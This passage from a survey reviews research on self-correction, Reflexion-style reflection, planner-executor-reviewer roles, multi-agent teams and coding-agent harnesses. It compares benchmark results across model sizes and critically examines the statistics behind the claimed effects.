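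| MATH, fine-tuned on corrections | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, untrained | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, Self-Refine prompts | 53.7 | 52.5 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| HumanEval, fine-tuned on corrections | 56.1 | 54.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

On MATH, with Gemini 1.5 Flash, most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of right answers the model kept rose from 70% to 98%, while the share of errors it repaired rose from 10% to 15%. This moved the threshold from 24% to 86%, so review helped even though the trained model also started from a higher accuracy. On HumanEval, with the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, the number of repairs nearly doubled. Removing the first stage of training cut the gain from revision on MATH from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus instead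 cut it to 2.6. Kumar and colleagues trained and tested only one round of revision.

Reasoning models now learn to correct themselves within a single response. Tsui found that their blind spot was close to zero and sometimes negative, and traced the difference to training data. Typical examples in ordinary instruction data contain no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while two collections of text from reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 per example. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on only 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76%. On GSM8K solutions with added errors, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was its own but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was the user's, so the smaller blind spot partly reflects worse performance after users' errors.

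A separate review can still help recent models. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged whether a recommendation held despite errors in the simulator behind it, and then reviewed their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors, which raised its score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for a gain of one point.

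## Reflection on feedback from the environment

Unlike self-critique, reflection can draw on feedback from the environment, such as a failed test, a rejected command or a lost game.

### The Reflexion loop

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of this scaffold. Its three parts are an actor (often a ReAct agent), an evaluator that scores the actor's attempts, and a model that writes the lessons. The evaluator can be a language model, a set of tests or a simple rule.

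1. The actor attempts the task, which produces a trajectory *τ*ₜ.
2. The evaluator gives the trajectory a score, *r*ₜ.
3. If the score indicates failure, the reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson.
4. The software adds the lesson to a memory that usually holds only the latest one to three.
5. The environment resets, and the actor tries again with the memory in its context.

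In one household game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it searched the drawers, found a mug on desk 1 and picked it up. There was a lamp on the same desk, but the agent went to desk 2 and tried twice to use the lamp from there. Nothing happened, and the attempt failed. The agent then wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

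The advice about the order was wrong, since the agent again took the mug first and succeeded. The useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location, which the agent had learned from the environment.

### What an outside signal changes

External feedback can show which attempts need revising, and sometimes what went wrong. Even a plain "right" or "wrong" helps if it is reliable, because the model then keeps its right answers (*k* = 1 in the keep-and-repair formula).

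Shinn and colleagues used a different feedback signal for each type of task. On HotpotQA, the software compared each answer with the correct one. ALFWorld only reports when a task is complete, so they added a rule that ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests, and the software ran them.

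Shinn and colleagues also measured the effects of the tests and the written lessons separately, using GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt, 68% with both tests and lessons, 60% with tests alone, and 52% with lessons alone. They explain the drop by saying that without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct, so it kept making harmful edits. The rise and the drop are only four problems each, so both could be due to chance.

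Misleading feedback can cancel the benefit of reflection. On HumanEval's Python problems, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%, but on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the score fell from 80% to 77%. The model wrote its own tests and revised programs that failed them, and these tests were less reliable on MBPP. Of the programs that passed, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Of the programs that failed, 59% were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval.

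Tools can also return false information. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that in prompted reflection, the model that failed also writes the critique. It therefore rarely questions a tool result that looks normal but is wrong.

### Early results and the weaker model

Reflexion's main results are now mostly of historical interest. In ALFWorld, a GPT-3 agent using ReAct and Reflexion solved 130 of 134 games within 12 attempts. A ReAct agent that also got repeated attempts but wrote no lessons stopped improving after six or seven, and its success rate was 22 percentage points lower. On WebShop, Reflexion made no clear difference. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving or writing useful lessons. They suggest WebShop's search engine required more varied searches than the agent could come up with.

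They compared three OpenAI models on 100 HotpotQA questions, using ReAct with and without Reflexion.

| Model | ReAct | With Reflexion | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 30% | 55% | +25 | +1.05 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% | 38% | +12 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 51% | +12 | +0.49 |

The oldest model gained most, and GPT-4 gained no more than GPT-3.5. However, these gains relied on the correct answers as the signal.

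The much weaker StarChat-beta, an open coding model, solved 26% of the HumanEval problems both with and without Reflexion, averaged over eight trials. Shinn and colleagues conclude that the ability to specify corrections emerges only in stronger, larger models, but one model is weak evidence for that. StarChat-beta also had to write its own tests, so it may have failed at writing tests rather than at learning from the results. Taken with the HotpotQA scores, the result suggests that a model needs some minimum ability to benefit, but not that the benefit keeps growing above that level.

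### Reflection within a game

Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, tested four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on games from a benchmark called SmartPlay:

- **Bandit:** find out which of two slot machines pays more.
- **Rock Paper Scissors:** play against an opponent that favours certain moves.
- **Tower of Hanoi:** move three disks to another rod without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
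- **Messenger:** pick up a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy, with the objects described in varying words.

Each agent had a base prompt and up to two of three added modules: reflection, an oracle and a planner. After every step, the reflection module reviews the actions and rewards so far. The software deletes the module's notes when the game ends, whereas in Reflexion lessons carry over to the next attempt. The oracle writes general rules for playing, changes them between games and keeps a change only if the score improves. The planner simulates up to three moves ahead and chooses the agent's next action.

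The table gives the median of three runs. Scores in the first two games count the best available moves, and Hanoi scores count correctly moved disks. Messenger scores are rewards, with −1 for an error and +1 for a success.

| Game and model | Base | Reflection | Reflection and oracle | Reflection and planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit, Llama3-8B | 40.35 | 37.4 | 37 | 34 |
| Bandit, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 34.2 | 31.5 | 29 | 27 |
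| Bandit, DeepSeek-R1-14B | 41.0 | 34.55 | 38 | 32.05 |
| Bandit, Llama3.3-70B | 41.7 | 41.5 | 44 | 40 |
| Rock Paper Scissors, Llama3-8B | 17.15 | 16.4 | 26 | 17 |
| Rock Paper Scissors, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16.5 | 19.7 | 18 | 11 |
| Rock Paper Scissors, DeepSeek-R1-14B | 18.8 | 20.05 | 20 | 20.05 |
| Rock Paper Scissors, Llama3.3-70B | 22.2 | 26.8 | 29 | 30 |
| Hanoi, Llama3-8B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
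| Hanoi, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1-14B | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hanoi, Llama3.3-70B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Messenger, Llama3-8B | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Messenger, Mistral-Nemo-12B | −0.2 | −0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| Messenger, DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Messenger, Llama3.3-70B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | −1 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that these techniques mainly benefit smaller models on complex games. For reflection alone, their results mostly show the opposite. The 70-billion-parameter model lost least in Bandit and gained most in Rock Paper Scissors and Messenger. Only the Hanoi results fit the claim. There, reflection raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.2 to 0.9 and lowered the largest model's from 2.0 to 1.0. But that gain only brought the small model level with random moves, which also scored 0.9 in a follow-up test.

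The claim fits the oracle and planner results better. In Hanoi and Messenger, neither module raised the largest model's median above its baseline, while both raised Mistral-Nemo's. But three runs are very few for scores this variable. With the planner in Messenger, Mistral-Nemo scored −1, 1 and 1, and Llama3.3-70B scored −1, −1 and 1, so the two medians would be equal if a single run had gone differently. In the five-run follow-up, the large gain in the main table almost disappeared. Mistral-Nemo reached the goal in 7.8% of Messenger games with reflection and the planner, and in 7.0% with the base prompt.

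The effects of reflection alone are more consistent. In eight of the 16 combinations of game and model, the three runs with reflection all scored higher than the three base runs, or all scored lower. If reflection made no difference, this would happen in about one combination in ten. So reflection seems to change how these models play, but whether it helps or hurts depends on the game. Five of the eight changes were gains and three were losses, and the largest model had two of the gains and one of the losses.

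The agents' reflections help explain this. In Bandit, the best strategy is to find the better machine and stay with it. The agents wrote that they should avoid pulling the same machine too often, so they kept going back to the worse one. In Hanoi, they correctly identified in their reflections the recurring mistake of placing a larger disk on a smaller one, but went on making it. The rewards in Hanoi also gave them little to learn from, because a legal move earned nothing unless it solved the puzzle.

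The follow-up also tested Mistral-Nemo on an easier version of Hanoi with two disks. The table gives the share of puzzles solved.

| Method | Standard prompt | Prompt lists the legal moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 2% | 44% |
| Reflection | 20% | 66% |
| Random moves | 32% | 56% |

Reflection helped with both prompts, but it beat random play only when the prompt listed the legal moves. Random play can't use that list, so the rise in its score from 32% to 56% is presumably due to chance and suggests how noisy these scores are. Reflection also beat the base prompt by 14 and 26 points in two other versions with more informative rewards. So reflection can evidently help a fairly small model when the puzzle is simple enough.

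### Swapping modules across model sizes

*AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which researchers can change an agent's reasoning, memory or reflection module without changing the rest. Its most useful benchmark for comparing model sizes is DeliveryBench, where the agent works as a food courier in a simulated city. The agent chooses orders, plans routes, charges its scooter and has to deliver on time. The table gives profit per hour in dollars, averaged over three runs. All the agents used the same basic memory of recent steps.

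| Model | No added module | ReAct | ReAct and Reflexion | Change from ReAct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −2.89 | −4.55 | −4.54 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | −8.54 | −9.91 | −20.06 | −10.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.13 | 12.64 | 14.69 | +2.05 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.89 | 18.57 | 27.41 | +8.84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning off | 8.27 | 9.49 | 27.88 | +18.39 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning on | 13.83 | 26.97 | 33.58 | +6.61 |
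| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.73 | 31.53 | 32.93 | +1.40 |
| GPT-5 | 21.54 | 30.39 | 40.54 | +10.15 |

Of the four smaller Qwen models, only the largest two gained from Reflexion, which fits the idea that a model must be capable enough to write and use a good lesson. But the 27-billion-parameter model did worse with ReAct than with no added module, and Reflexion only brought it back to about its original level. Its gain may therefore just offset the loss caused by ReAct.

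Chen and colleagues also added Reflexion to six other combinations of reasoning and memory modules for three of these models. Over all seven combinations, the average change was +$4.33 for the 27-billion-parameter model, +$1.94 for the 9-billion-parameter model and −$0.68 for the smallest. The models rank in the same order as before, but the changes vary widely within each model. For the 9-billion-parameter model, they ranged from a loss of $13.13 to a gain of $14.60, depending on the other modules.

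Built-in reasoning seems to reduce the benefit of Reflexion, possibly because Reflexion prompts some of the thinking that a reasoning model already does. The 397-billion-parameter model gained nearly three times as much from Reflexion with reasoning off as with it on, and the 9-billion-parameter model gained $4.38 with reasoning off and $2.05 with it on. Greater size also makes a model more capable, but here it increased the benefit.

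The published DeliveryBench profits for GPT-5 mini match those for Qwen3.5-9B in every row and contradict the paper's text, so they are probably a copying error. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini on three benchmarks scored by success rate. Adding Reflexion to ReAct lowered GPT-5 mini's score from 40% to 10% on MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles, and from 40% to 30% on ALFRED, a set of household tasks in 3D scenes. Its score rose from 20% to 40% on RoboTHOR, where the agent must find objects in realistic rooms. For Qwen3.5-27B, the only change was on ALFRED, from 40% to 50%.

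These success rates are very weak evidence about any one model. Chen and colleagues list ten tasks for MiniGrid, ten for RoboTHOR and seven for ALFRED, so one task can change a score by 10 percentage points or more. They acknowledge that they couldn't repeat every test and that some results may reflect sampling variation.

One DeliveryBench run shows how feedback can help within an attempt. GPT-5 mini had collected two orders, but the game kept rejecting its commands to put the food in its delivery bag. The agent used Self-Refine to review each action before taking it, and the review could draw on the game's error messages. At first, the review only suggested a different format, and the command failed again. It then recommended looking inside the bag before retrying. The agent did so, packed the orders with two simpler commands and continued its deliveries. Chen and colleagues conclude that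 reflection is most useful for this sort of local error.

### From noticing a failure to avoiding it

Knowing that an attempt failed is much easier than knowing why. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,821 recorded agent runs from six types of task and labelled the main failures. They then asked Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 whether each run could have gone better, which steps contained the failure, and what caused it.

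GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B both answered the first question correctly about 94% of the time. This may not mean much, since the researchers selected runs that contained failures, and a model could score well by always answering yes. Fewer than 30% of the runs passed all three stages. GPT-4.1 was better at finding the faulty steps and at diagnosing them. When told where to look, it named the right type of failure 56% of the time, compared with 45% for Qwen3-32B. The two models come from different developers, so the gap between them may not be due to size.

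*BenchTrace* tests whether lessons change behaviour. It gives an agent a past run with a certain type of failure, then runs without that type, and then places the agent just before a point where it could make a similar mistake. Only a fully correct reflection was strongly associated with avoiding the mistake. The link may not be causal, since some failures may be easier both to explain and to avoid. The agents also forgot early lessons as they saw more unrelated runs, and lessons from one context sometimes did harm in another.

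Even recent models don't always benefit from earlier experience. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had agents solve text-based mazes with or without seven tutorial mazes beforehand. When an agent failed a maze in a sequence, it was prompted to consider what had gone wrong before continuing. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores with both prompts and at both levels of reasoning effort. They helped the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower effort level tested, but their effects at maximum effort were smaller and mixed. Rodionov tested the whole tutorial experience rather than written lessons alone, so the longer context may have caused some of the harm.

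Training is another way to teach reflection to a small model. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong and colleagues had nine models attempt tasks with realistic tool errors, then extracted 1,170 recovery lessons by comparing successful and failed runs. They put the relevant lesson in the prompt while a model generated a successful recovery, then removed the lesson from the training example. Training on these examples taught the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to recover without seeing the lesson. They report that after further reinforcement learning with noisy tools, the model averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks, higher than with the other training and reflection methods they compared.

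## Separate planner, executor and reviewer roles

A scaffold can also split a task among a planner, an executor and a reviewer. When one model fills all these roles, any benefit must come from the instructions in each prompt, what the prompt omits, or the extra model calls.

### What passes between the roles

Starace's planner-actor-rater scaffold works as a loop.

1. The planner reads the question and any earlier turns, then lists the next steps. It has no tools, and its prompt forbids it to answer the question.
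2. The actor follows the latest plan using tools. Its prompt tells it to build on steps that worked, avoid repeating failed ones, and submit an answer in the required format.
3. The rater judges whether the answer is correct and in the right format. If it rejects the answer, it gives a short reason, and the planner revises the plan.

The planner-then-executor scaffold has no such loop, so the plan stays fixed even if the executor discovers that a step is impossible.

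Each handover can introduce errors. A plan may rest on a wrong guess about what the tools will return, or leave out something the executor needs. The reviewer doesn't have the correct answer, so it can approve a wrong answer or reject a right one, as in self-critique.

Dividing the work can also create unnecessary steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PlanCraft, a test of crafting items in Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. When a coordinator split the job between three agents, one researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and the third did the crafting. The first two agents were unnecessary, since looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

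### The GAIA comparison

Starace's test of these scaffolds on GAIA is the most detailed comparison of role division across models. Starace registered four predictions before collecting the data:

- For at least one model, the best and worst scaffolds would differ by at least 10 points on Level 1, the easiest level.
- The gap between best and worst scaffold would be smaller for the strongest models.
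- Planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1.
- Planner-then-executor would do best on questions that come with files to read.

Five models each answered 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 questions from GAIA, with three attempts per question under each scaffold, for a total of 6,255 attempts. GAIA's own software scored the answers.

A provider error complicates the results for the Claude models. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its published client software couldn't read, which caused 314 attempts to fail. All of them used one of the two scaffolds with separate roles. Starace analysed several "slices" of the data. In the primary slice, every failed attempt counts as wrong, while the robust slice leaves out those 314. A third slice includes only questions that every combination of model and scaffold completed at least once, and its results are close to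 the primary ones.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the robust slice. The last column is the gap between the best and worst scaffolds, in percentage points.

| Level and model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 25 |
| Level 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 13 |
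| Level 1, Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 3 |
| Level 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 6 |
| Level 1, GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 4 |
| Level 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 |
| Level 2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 |
| Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 |
| Level 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 |
| Level 2, GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 |

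Among the Claude models, the gap shrank with each higher tier on Level 1, as predicted, but not on Level 2. In the primary slice, it didn't shrink steadily on either level. From Haiku to Opus, that slice's gaps were 23, 7 and 13 points on Level 1 and 20, 10 and 14 points on Level 2.

Haiku's large gap comes mainly from planner-then-executor, which cut its score roughly in half, to 22.6% in the primary slice and 23.4% in the robust slice, compared with 45.9% for ReAct in both. Planner-actor-rater raised Haiku's score by only 2.4 points in the robust slice, which could be due to chance. So even the Level 1 pattern in the robust slice doesn't show that roles help weak models most.

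In the robust slice, planner-actor-rater beat ReAct on Level 2 by 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. The benefit also grew with model tier when measured in log-odds (0.81, 0.97 and 1.40). The gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were small enough to be due to chance, so the third prediction held only for the Claude models.

Starace's regression, which pools both levels, confirms that scaffold effects differ between models, but it provides much weaker evidence that Opus benefits more than Haiku from planner-actor-rater. The difference between their gains is barely significant in the robust slice (p = 0.049) and almost zero in the primary slice. Level 2 gains in the primary slice were 11 points for Haiku, 10 for Sonnet and 14 for Opus.

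The true gains probably lie between those measured on the two slices. Some of the failed attempts would have succeeded without the error, so the primary slice understates the benefit of separate roles. But the error tended to occur after the software removed earlier web addresses from the conversation to save space. If this happened more often on hard questions, which take longer, the robust slice overstates the benefit.

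A bigger problem is that only ReAct had a web browser, so the difference in tools may explain part of the gains over it. Comparing the two role scaffolds, which had the same tools, avoids this problem. Haiku scored 25 points higher with planner-actor-rater on Level 1 and 26 points higher on Level 2. Sonnet and Opus scored about the same with both, and Gemini scored 11 points lower with planner-actor-rater on Level 2. A weak model may therefore need the chance to review and revise its plan, while a strong model can work from a single plan. This pattern fits the common view better than the comparison with ReAct does, although Haiku's gain on Level 1 came mostly from avoiding the harm of a fixed plan.

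Agents with separate roles also made fewer tool calls. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22.0 calls per attempt, planner-actor-rater 8.8 and planner-then-executor 6.4, though browsing page by page may account for some of ReAct's extra calls. Among attempts that included a tool error, 38% still ended in a correct answer with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. Starace suggests that the rater may catch errors and that a written plan may survive a failed step, but didn't test either explanation.

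The prediction about files failed. Planner-then-executor had a clear extra advantage on questions with documents in only one of ten combinations of model and level in the primary slice, and in none in the robust slice. The test was weak, because only 16 questions came with documents, Haiku failed most of them, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct.

Starace ran all the models with built-in reasoning off, mainly to control costs, although the registered plan was to leave it on. The results may not apply to reasoning models, especially since the planner's reasoning accounted for most of the benefit in Żywot and colleagues' test of small agents.

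### Roles designed around a small model's failures

A weak model might benefit more from roles that target its usual mistakes. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Three Roles, One Model*, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on AppWorld. They found that many failures began when the model used an app's function without reading the documentation. It guessed the wrong parameters, kept guessing after each error message, and filled its context until it lost the access tokens it needed to stay logged in, then started collecting them again.

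Their scaffold calls the same model in up to three roles at each step:

- **Summariser:** shortens the history once it gets too long, but copies access tokens and earlier results word for word.
- **Agent:** reads the shortened history and writes the next piece of code.
- **Corrector:** checks and rewrites the code before it runs.

If *h* is the history, *o* the latest result and *d* the relevant documentation, a step consists of

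*h*′ = summarise(*h*), *a* = act(*h*′, *o*), *a*′ = correct(*a*, *d*)

and the software runs *a*′. If the previous step failed, the corrector also sees its error message. It never sees the history, which should keep it from adopting the agent's mistaken assumptions.

McClendon and colleagues tested two versions of the model on 168 tasks. The full-precision version had a context of 12,000 tokens. The other version's weights were compressed to four bits each, which left enough memory for a context of 32,000 tokens.

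| Version and tasks | No added roles | Three roles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision, all tasks | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Full precision, easiest tasks | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| Compressed, all tasks | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Compressed, easiest tasks | 5.3% | 14.0% |

With the added roles, the full-precision version solved six more tasks and the compressed one five more, so either gain could be due to chance. Almost all of the improvement came from the easiest tasks. The full-precision version solved none of the harder ones, with or without the added roles.

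The corrector seems to have contributed more than the summariser. On its own, it raised the compressed version's score from 3.0% to 4.8%. With both roles, failures from wrong parameters fell from 29 to 15, while planning failures rose from 43 to 54. McClendon and colleagues argue that fixing the mechanical errors exposed the model's weak planning. On the hardest tasks, the corrector sometimes made up values such as access tokens, because the real ones were in the history it couldn't see.

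The low baseline makes these results harder to interpret. McClendon and colleagues cite another study in which the same model, without added memory, averaged 14.97% over four attempts per task. They attribute the higher score to the repeated attempts, but averaging several attempts doesn't raise the expected success rate. Their scaffold may therefore have partly made up for a restrictive set-up, such as the short context. They also didn't try the roles on a larger model, so we can't tell from this test whether small models benefit more.

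### How capable the reviewer needs to be

A reviewer that uses the same model has the same weaknesses as the agent it reviews. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by having a second session of the same model check each response before the software carries it out. The reviewer either approves the response or writes a full replacement. It sees everything the agent sees and has no access to the correct answer.

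Ye and colleagues tested a reviewer with no added guidance and one that could consult procedures, checks and tool descriptions developed from earlier failures on the same kind of task. They also tried building that guidance directly into the agent's harness, without a reviewer. The table shows success rates in percent on 100 chemistry problems from the USPTO set, where the agent must work out which chemicals react to form a given product.

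| Model | No reviewer | Reviewer, no guidance | Reviewer with guidance | Guidance in harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 53 | 67 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31 | 30 | 60 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 32.3 | 57 | 58 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16 | 12 | 36 | 48 |

Without guidance, the weakest model's score fell from 16% to 12% when it reviewed its own work, a difference of only four problems that could be due to chance. The reviewer didn't clearly help the stronger models either. For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it raised the average over three benchmarks by just 0.6 points. Assigning a model the role of reviewer apparently adds little if the model has no new information.

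All four models improved substantially with guidance. The three stronger models did about as well with a guided reviewer as with the guidance built into the harness. Qwen did 12 points worse with the reviewer, which replaced 66% of the steps it checked. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model has to be capable enough to judge when to intervene.

If one model isn't capable enough, the scaffold can give the roles to different models. In *DeReAct*, Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the agent from a critic, which blocks invalid actions, and a context manager, which records facts confirmed by the environment and decides whether the task is complete. They compared this with ordinary ReAct, averaging success rates over three attempts per task.

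| Agent model | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9% → 41.4% | 37.0% → 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% → 54.5% | 48.9% → 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% → 62.6% | 65.9% → 65.6% |

The gain shrinks as the baseline rises, in both percentage points and log-odds, which supports the common view. Some of Qwen's gain may come from taking more steps, though, since its median GAIA run grew from 7 to 28.

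The context manager's capacity also affects the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 managed context for the two weaker agents, while Opus managed its own. When Haiku replaced Opus as context manager, with the other settings unchanged, the Opus agent's GAIA score fell from 62.6% to 56.6%, well below ReAct's. A context manager that helps a weak agent can therefore lower a strong agent's score.

A reviewer that rejects answers often isn't necessarily useful. In Vohra and colleagues' tests without the critic, the context manager rejected over 90% of Qwen's proposed final answers on both benchmarks. This setup raised Qwen's score by 4.9 points on GAIA but lowered it by 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified. On the coding tasks, a separate model judged that only 37% of the context manager's records preserved the evidence well.

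The added roles improved how the Opus agent reached its answers, even though its GAIA score barely changed. The share of runs with complete evidence rose from 61% to 70%, and the share with an acknowledged guess fell from 21% to 15%. GAIA gives full credit for a correct guess, so its scores don't capture this improvement.

### The claim that coordination stops paying

Kim and colleagues propose that once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents lowers the score. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. The agents in a team worked independently, reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or reported to a coordinator while also talking to each other. All the systems had the same total reasoning budget.

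The table shows average success rates across the models, with the benchmarks in order of the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with coordinator | Best type of team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
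| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |

These averages only partly fit a threshold at 45%. Teams gained a lot on only one of the three benchmarks below it, and the best type of team gained slightly on Workbench, where the single agent had its highest score. The two largest effects seem to depend on the kind of task. In financial analysis, agents can research news, company filings and operations separately and then combine their findings, whereas in crafting each step depends on the one before. Kim and colleagues make the same point. Six benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of task structure from that of the single agent's score.

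The threshold comes from a regression. If *P* is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above the average, the estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236·*P*

This becomes negative when *P* exceeds 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

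The second number measures the saturation effect, and it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding because the single agent's score remains significant as a separate term. But that term only shows that systems tend to score higher where a single agent also does well, not that adding agents becomes less useful.

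They also checked the 45% rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, using SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it held in 94% of them. But each score came from only 20 tasks and had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that this check used the best of the four teams. Below the threshold, there were therefore four chances for a team to beat the single agent by luck.

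Later work disagrees about how far the claim extends. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a team already close to its maximum performance gains little from more agents. *PACE* (2026) argues that an apparent threshold in raw accuracy can result from the choice of scale alone, and recommends comparing log-odds instead. It also recommends matching computation, since a team's gain at a low baseline may come from extra computation.

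*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* tested the claim on customer service and found that a single agent was the better choice at every level of capability, including below 45%. The paper suggests that teams struggle because customers reveal information turn by turn, so a coordinator can't divide the work in advance. But only two results were clearly below 45%, and using a different simulated customer turned one tie near the threshold into a 10-point gain for the team.

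Teams and role scaffolds can also help models that start above 45% when they don't have to share a fixed budget. In Vohra and colleagues' test, Sonnet 4.5 started at 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified and gained 5.2 points. Opus 4.7 started at 55.8% on Starace's Level 2 questions and gained 14 points from planner-actor-rater, even in the primary slice, though different tools may account for part of that gain.

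## Prescribed workflows and tools in coding agents

Developers structure coding agents with more than planner and reviewer roles. Products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also prescribe a workflow, supply tools and control how much of the earlier work stays in the model's context. Developers make these choices before the model receives a task, so a rule that keeps a weak model on track may hinder a strong one.

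### What developers fix in advance

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that crashes when it opens an empty file. The harness may settle several things for it:

- The prompt tells the model to explore the code, write a plan, make the edit and then run the tests.
- The model gets separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and the software may reject an edit to a file the model hasn't read.
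- The software stops any command that runs longer than a set time, even if the tests need longer.
- When the record of the work gets too long, the software deletes old results or replaces them with a summary.

Prescribed workflows and tools take up a lot of text. Codex starts a session with about 15,100 tokens of fixed instructions and 23 tools, and Claude Code starts with about 8,500 tokens and 22 tools (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI*).

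Minimal agents such as mini-SWE-agent leave most of these choices to the model. The only tool in mini-SWE-agent is a shell, so the model has to write a command to read, search or change a file. The agent's developers still make some choices. Barbaste and colleagues divide a harness into seven subsystems and find some form of each in all eleven coding agents they examined, including mini-SWE-agent.

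Minimal agents compare well with more elaborate ones. *What Does a Harness Buy?* compared mini-SWE-agent with Claude Code and OpenCode, and found that switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. However, OpenCode led in some of Hu and colleagues' tests.

Such comparisons can't show which part of a harness helps or hurts, because the products differ in almost everything. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their own harness, in which they could change one part at a time. They ran it with three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters), which gives a rare comparison of agents within one model family. They also ran it with Mistral-Medium-3.5, which has 128 billion parameters, to see whether the results held for another developer's model.

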